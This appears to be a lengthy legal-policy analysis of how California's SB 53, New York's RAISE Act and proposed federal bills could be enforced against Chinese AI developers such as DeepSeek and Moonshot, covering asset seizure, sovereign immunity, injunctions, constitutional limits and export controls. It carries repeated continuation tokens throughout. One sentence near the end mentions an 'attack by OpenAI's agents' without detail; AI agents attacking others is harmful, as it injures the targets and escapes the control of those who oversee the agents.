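For collecting a penalty from Moonshot, the most useful asset would be money that American companies owe it. If Amazon owed Moonshot a share of Amazon's revenue from K3, a court could order Amazon to pay the state instead. This works only if the money is owed to the company that lost the case. A judgment against the Beijing developer would not automatically cover payments owed to its Singapore affiliate.

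DeepSeek's income from API customers passes through payment companies, and a court could order an American one to freeze DeepSeek's balance. Judges in Chicago regularly freeze the PayPal and Amazon accounts of Chinese sellers accused of trademark infringement. New York law also lets a plaintiff ask for a freeze before trial if the defendant is a foreign company not registered to do business in the state. DeepSeek could limit how much is frozen by moving its money out quickly or using a payment company outside the United States.

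A Chinese developer's bank accounts in China are even harder to collect from. Bank of China has a branch in New York, but the state's highest court held in *Motorola v. Standard Chartered* (2014) that an order served on a bank's New York branch does not freeze accounts at its branches abroad.

A state might also try to seize the domain name deepseek.com. Verisign, a company in Virginia, runs the registry for all .com domain names. In *Office Depot v. Zuccarini* (2010), the Ninth Circuit treated domain names as property that a creditor can seize. But Virginia's Supreme Court had held in *Network Solutions v. Umbro* (2000) that they were contracts for a service and that creditors could not take them, so the attempt would probably fail in Virginia.

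### Sovereign immunity for state-run developers

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign governments from most lawsuits in American courts, including state courts. The protection extends to a company if the government directly owns most of its shares. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that owning a company through another company is not enough.

DeepSeek gets no protection, since the state-backed fund owns less than half a percent of it. Whether China Telecom qualifies depends on which company in the group trained the model. The government directly owns the parent, but the company listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai is a subsidiary and would probably not qualify. A research institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory might qualify as an arm of the government even without shareholders, depending on who created and controls it.

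The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has an exception to immunity for commercial activity. A state-owned company that sold API access to Californians would fall within it. A state-owned laboratory that gave its weights away would argue that it was doing research, not business. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the test is whether a private company could do the same kind of thing, whatever the government's motive. Private companies routinely publish weights, so releasing a model looks commercial. California would also have to tie the claim closely enough to the United States, through either activity or a direct effect there.

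Winning that argument would not guarantee payment. The act separately limits which property a creditor can seize, and a laboratory with no American business is unlikely to have any that qualifies. These questions may never arise in New York, because the state's definition of a "person" appears to exclude governmental bodies from the RAISE Act.

### Injunctions under general state law

The attorneys general also have older, broader laws that do not depend on training compute or revenue. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that the legislature deliberately wrote the law in "broad, sweeping" language. A judge can order a company to stop the practice and return money it gained, and can impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation.

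The law could help with smaller frontier developers, which must publish transparency reports but face no penalty under SB 53 if they don't. The word "unlawful" lets a plaintiff base a claim on a violation of another statute. California could therefore argue that a company with $100 million in revenue acts unlawfully when it deploys a frontier model without a report, and ask a judge to order it to publish one.

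The company would answer that the legislature chose to penalize only large developers, and that the attorney general cannot use another law to undo that choice. But SB 53 provides that it does not limit remedies under existing law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce rules from a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under the statute itself. That supports at least an injunction. Penalties would be harder to justify, because they would erase the distinction the legislature drew between large and small developers.

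Penalties could be much larger than under SB 53 if a court counts each misleading message or affected customer as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. It would be difficult to count a single missing report as many violations, but easier to count false safety claims repeated to many customers. A case about such claims would not need SB 53, so it could concern DeepSeek's existing models, which are well below that law's compute threshold.

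In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction, restitution and damages against a business that commits repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. Conduct that affects more than one person can count as repeated, so one missing report might be enough. The RAISE Act preserves remedies under other laws. As in California, section 63(12) could therefore give the state a way to act against a developer below the revenue threshold.

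An injunction could order DeepSeek to publish its report or to stop selling the model in the state until it did. If DeepSeek disobeyed, the judge could fine it for contempt, and the state would again have to find money to collect.

### App stores, cloud companies and payment firms

A state could get around that problem by acting through companies that DeepSeek relies on to reach Americans. Apple and Google distribute its app, Hugging Face distributes its weights, and payment companies process its customers' cards. An injunction generally binds a defendant's agents and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant disobey, but doing ordinary business with DeepSeek under arrangements made before the lawsuit does not necessarily count as helping.

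California's Supreme Court has made it hard to get such orders against websites. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against a former client over defamatory Yelp reviews, and the trial judge ordered Yelp to remove them. The Supreme Court overturned the order against Yelp, relying on section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users publish. Hugging Face could argue that section 230 also protects it when a user posts model weights. The law would be less useful to a cloud company that runs the model itself and sells the output.

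Officials can also ask companies to act voluntarily. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal and left them to decide whether to remove it. In the United States, a request that sounds like a threat carries legal risks. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressured insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The department now houses the state's AI office. If the office, without a court order, pressed a company to stop selling access to a Chinese model, the company could cite that case.

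### What happened in other cases

Italy's data protection authority acted quickly against DeepSeek in January 2025, but it did not fully cut off access. It asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, after the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. People who had already installed the app could often keep using it, and many could still use the website.

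DeepSeek later became more cooperative. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a separate investigation into whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case around the end of 2025 after DeepSeek agreed to improve its warnings, including in Italian. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 after a privacy inquiry, appointed a local representative and changed its privacy policy. Downloads resumed that April.

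American states have had more success with Chinese-founded companies that have a large US business. In 2022, New York obtained $1.9 million from Zoetop, the Hong Kong company that then owned the fashion retailer Shein, over its handling of a data breach. Arkansas sued the shopping app Temu in 2024, and Nebraska and Kentucky followed in 2025. The defendants included Temu's American company and its parent, PDD Holdings, whose shares trade on Nasdaq. Those states could serve legal papers on a company in the United States, and the business they sued depended on American customers.

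Some Chinese developers would comply with New York's law even if the state could not enforce it abroad, which is the best reply to Eden's complaint that it cannot. The seven-item report costs little, and a lawsuit could scare off customers whose business is worth far more. Before signing a revenue-sharing deal, a large cloud company may also demand a written promise that a model complies with American law. Companies that list their shares must tell investors about serious legal disputes, as MiniMax did in its Hong Kong prospectus after Disney and other film studios sued it in California for copyright infringement in 2025.

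This reply is strongest for Alibaba and fairly strong for Moonshot, which wants American cloud companies to sell its models. It is weaker for DeepSeek, which plans to list in Shanghai and has no large American partner to lose. DeepSeek changed its practices in South Korea when its app was missing from app stores there, but a $2 million penalty that California could not collect would put much less pressure on it.

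## Constitutional limits and federal action

A Chinese developer would probably lose a constitutional challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, mainly because neither law treats foreign companies differently from American ones. Congress could still override both. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace them with similar federal duties and much larger penalties, and it would also cover Chinese developers. The federal government has tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to American chips, but as of early December 2026 it is not known to have banned their models.

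### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer a limit on the states from this power, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), it also may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits.

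The most important recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so the producers argued that the law in practice controlled farms elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the law and rejected a general rule against state laws that change how businesses operate in other states. It also rejected the producers' claim that the law imposed an excessive burden, though the justices disagreed about why.

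In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue against many state AI laws on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A pork producer could follow California's rule everywhere, keep separate pigs for California, or leave the California market. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that the developer of an open model has no such choice, because someone else can bring the model into New York even if the developer forbids it. They also cite a 2025 federal appeals court decision that struck down a Minnesota drug-price law for controlling sales in other states.

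Perault and Ramaswamy are right that a developer cannot keep published weights out of one state. But the burden is small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. At the prices used earlier, a developer below the revenue threshold would spend about $225 million on 10^26 operations and then have to write a seven-item report. In *Ross*, the dissenting justices put the cost of California's rule at $290 million to $348 million, and California still won. Perault and Ramaswamy also wrote in September 2025 about the June version of the RAISE Act and a California bill on automated decisions, both of which required more than the current laws do.

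Discrimination would be even harder to prove. a16z concedes in its article that few AI proposals explicitly discriminate against out-of-state companies, and SB 53's heaviest duties fall on Californian companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. New York has fewer large developers, so its law mostly burdens out-of-state companies, but that alone does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld Maryland's ban on oil refiners running petrol stations in the state, even though every refiner was from another state.

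A developer would have a stronger constitutional objection if California applied SB 53 to a model offered only in China, because *Ross* did not approve laws that directly regulate sales with no link to the state. A court would probably rule for the developer under the presumption against extraterritorial reach, without deciding the constitutional question.

### Foreign commerce and foreign affairs

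Courts examine state laws more strictly when they affect trade with other countries. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the county had taxed Japanese companies' shipping containers, which were used only in international trade and which Japan already taxed in full. The Supreme Court struck down the tax, partly because it would prevent the United States from speaking with one voice in foreign trade.

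A Chinese developer could argue that Washington deals with Beijing over AI and that individual states should not interfere. *Barclays Bank v. Franchise Tax Board* (1994) is a good precedent against that argument. California taxed multinational companies by a formula based on their worldwide income, and foreign governments had protested for years. The Supreme Court upheld the tax because Congress knew about it and had not forbidden it, and executive branch statements against such taxes were not enough to invalidate it. Congress likewise knows about SB 53 and the RAISE Act and has so far left them in place.

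A related doctrine, foreign-affairs preemption, voids state laws that conflict with federal foreign policy. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized bidders for state contracts if they did business in Burma. Congress had given the president flexible powers to sanction Burma, and the state law undercut them. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down, by five votes to four, a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The law conflicted with presidents' negotiations with Germany and other countries to settle Holocaust-era insurance claims through a voluntary process.

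*Garamendi* is a Chinese developer's best precedent, because it shows that a state can lose even when it demands only disclosure. But California's insurance law intervened in a specific dispute that the federal government was already settling with other governments. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address a danger from AI models, whoever makes them, and no known agreement with China covers what developers must publish. Such an agreement between the United States and China would make the developer's argument much stronger.

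Montana's attempt to ban TikTok shows how a state law can run into constitutional limits. The 2023 law named the app and would have lifted the ban if ByteDance had sold TikTok to a company outside the countries the federal government designates as foreign adversaries. In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), a federal judge preliminarily blocked the law before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause and intruded on federal foreign policy. Montana called the law consumer protection, but the judge concluded that the legislature was more interested in China's role in TikTok than in protecting consumers.

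Amending SB 53 to require extra reports from Chinese companies would invite the same objection. Legislators' motives can matter as well as a law's wording. Bores's remark that New York's distillation clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek" is the kind of evidence a challenger would quote, although the clause named no country. Dropping the clause weakened the New York law's reach over Chinese models but made the rest of the law easier to defend.

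### The First Amendment

A developer could also object that the laws force it to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The frontier AI framework could face a similar challenge because it requires a company to explain its views on catastrophic risk. The seven-item report is much less vulnerable to this challenge, since courts give states more room to require companies to disclose plain facts about a product.

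DeepSeek faces an additional obstacle because the Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Alibaba's American subsidiary does have these rights, and an American developer could bring the same challenge. If a court then struck down the framework requirement for everyone, Chinese developers would benefit too.

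### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump's order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also set out possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The order does not suspend SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a president cannot repeal a state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas law even to carry out an international court's judgment.

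As of early December 2026, the Justice Department is not known to have sued over either law. A suit would have to rely on much the same Commerce Clause arguments that a16z makes. If the court struck down all of SB 53, the ruling would free DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as OpenAI, from the law.

In March 2026, the White House also recommended that Congress adopt a light national framework that would preempt, or displace, existing and future state AI laws, according to CSIS.

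### The FRONTIER Act and other preemption bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Section 9 would bar states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Generally applicable state laws would remain in force, so California could probably still sue over false safety claims under its Unfair Competition Law.

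The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover Chinese developers that do business with Americans. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, which Trahan's summary gives as 10^26 operations. In American law, foreign commerce usually means commerce between the United States and other countries. DeepSeek would qualify by selling API access to Americans, but a company that sold only to Chinese banks probably would not.

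The bill covers open weights more clearly than the state laws do. Deployment again includes making a model available for copying or modification, and the bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release calls for a new risk assessment. A substantial modification requires its own transparency report. If Kimi K3 had been a frontier model under this bill, Moonshot could have owed one report when it opened the API on 16 July and another when it published the weights on 27 July.

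The bill's heavier duties would apply to large frontier developers, defined as those whose corporate group took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. This test is more likely to cover DeepSeek than the states' $500 million revenue test, since DeepSeek has raised far more money than it has earned. But the bill counts only spending "in interstate or foreign commerce". DeepSeek could argue that the salaries it pays in Hangzhou fall into neither category, and that only spending with some American connection, such as chip purchases, should count. On that reading, several Chinese companies might stay in the lowest tier.

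The penalties are also much larger, and they apply to frontier developers of any size. For a missing framework or report, the maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. If Alibaba owed two documents and published neither for a year, the limit would be:

2 × 365 × $1 million = $730 million

The federal penalty would equal about two days of the Alibaba group's revenue, while the California penalty for the same omissions would be $2 million if each missing document counted as one violation. The federal act would displace California's law, but state attorneys general could opt in to enforce the act, so California could still sue. Because the claim would be federal, a court might also be able to consider DeepSeek's contacts with the whole country when deciding whether it has jurisdiction.

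Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the bill would let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. By default, the order would also cover versions that other people had fine-tuned or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. It would also bind anyone who knew of the order and acted together with the developer. The secretary could therefore restrict an American product built on a Chinese frontier model. Violating an order would carry the bill's highest penalty, up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

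As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Unpassed bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

Two other proposals would displace state laws for a limited time:

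- **The Great American AI Act**, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act supplies the text for one part of it, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains, and that text contains the definitions that would reach foreign companies and open weights.
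- **H.R. 5388**, from September 2025, proposes a temporary moratorium on state AI laws. It would relieve Chinese developers of state duties without putting them under comparable federal ones, whether or not they publish weights. The bill had not got past its referral to committees by March 2026, according to congress.wiki (2025).

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Federal policy toward Chinese developers has mostly concerned access to technology. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking American export controls to build Kimi K3. He wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably for training. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States does not allow Chinese companies to buy. He also accused Moonshot of distilling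 Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), The Next Web's report on the post.

*White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed about the chips. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not disclosed its hardware by the time it released the weights. Kratsios's accusation is a serious official claim, but the public therefore cannot check it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not help, because neither requires a developer to name its chips or the models it learned from.

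The chips determine how soon a Chinese company can reach the state laws' compute threshold. If a GB300 can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and runs at a quarter of that speed in training, the estimated 2.5 × 10^25 operations for K3 would take about 5,000 chips three months. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take about 20,000 chips. If export controls keep Moonshot from getting those chips, they also help keep its models outside SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

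The controls still let Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, effective immediately. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in China and several other countries must identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements. The rule could also give the department evidence, which California and New York lack, of how much computing power a Chinese developer rents abroad.

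### The Entity List, sanctions and bans

The Commerce Department's Entity List names organizations that need a licence to receive American goods, software and technology. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

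The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a model sends the company nothing. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), an account of reporting by Axios, therefore overstates the effect of a listing when it describes one as a way to block American access to a laboratory's technology. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its former name Zhipu, and Harvey still retrained Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Hugging Face also used GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026).

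In late November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. The department cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips, but it did not say that any diversion occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as an Alibaba subsidiary. Even if that is right, the listing does not cover the Alibaba companies that train and sell Qwen.

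Two stronger tools could cut off a developer's business with Americans. The Treasury Department could impose sanctions that freeze Moonshot's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it, which would end its talks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. It used that power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

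Both tools usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict the import of "information or informational materials". In 2020, federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked orders against TikTok. Moonshot or an American user could argue that published weights are informational materials too. The argument would be weaker for a paid service that runs on Moonshot's servers. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a ban itself, as it did with TikTok in 2024.

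In late August, the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026). By mid-October, it had neither imposed a ban nor put open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

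| Federal tool | What it restricts | Known position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Buying or renting advanced American chips | In force, tightened on 16 November |
| Entity List | Exports to a named company | Covers Z.ai, but not known to cover DeepSeek or Moonshot |
| Treasury sanctions | Nearly all American dealings with a company | None known against the developers discussed here |
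| Commerce powers over foreign technology | Sale or use of a product in the United States | No known ban on Chinese models |
| Limits on government use | Federal purchases and use | Wider bans proposed in Congress |

### Limits on government use

Congress has made more progress on restricting which AI models the government itself may use. The Senate's defense bill for the 2027 fiscal year would require the Defense Department to stop buying and using models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and other named Chinese companies. Zhou reports that it also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. The China FIREWALL Act would bar all federal agencies from using models from "foreign entities of concern" and software built on those models. Both were still bills in mid-October.

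These proposals cover companies that the state laws do not. They have no compute threshold, so they would apply to DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 now, and Cursor could not sell Composer 2 to the Pentagon without dealing with its Kimi base. They would also require an American supplier to find out where its model came from, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not. A business with no government customers would not have to change anything.

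States can also restrict their own use of Chinese models. New York banned DeepSeek from state government devices in February 2025. Such a rule is easier to defend than the Massachusetts law in *Crosby* because it protects the state's own data and does not punish companies for trading with a particular country.

### Restricting access and requiring disclosure

A federal ban would be more effective than SB 53 or the RAISE Act at keeping a Chinese model out of ordinary American businesses. Amazon and Databricks would stop offering it, and app stores would remove its app. But a ban would not require the developer to test for dangerous abilities or report an accident. The commentary on K3 argues that people in other countries could still download the model, so a ban would do little about cyberattacks from abroad.

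The federal government has no mandatory disclosure system to replace the state laws. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security set up only voluntary testing before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the testing framework the White House showed companies in August covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities but not American open-weight models. CAISI can test Chinese models once their weights are public, but by then anyone can use them.

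Federal restrictions could also make the state laws harder to enforce. If sanctions stopped Amazon from paying Moonshot a share of its K3 revenue, New York could no longer easily seize those payments, and Moonshot would lose its main commercial reason to comply.
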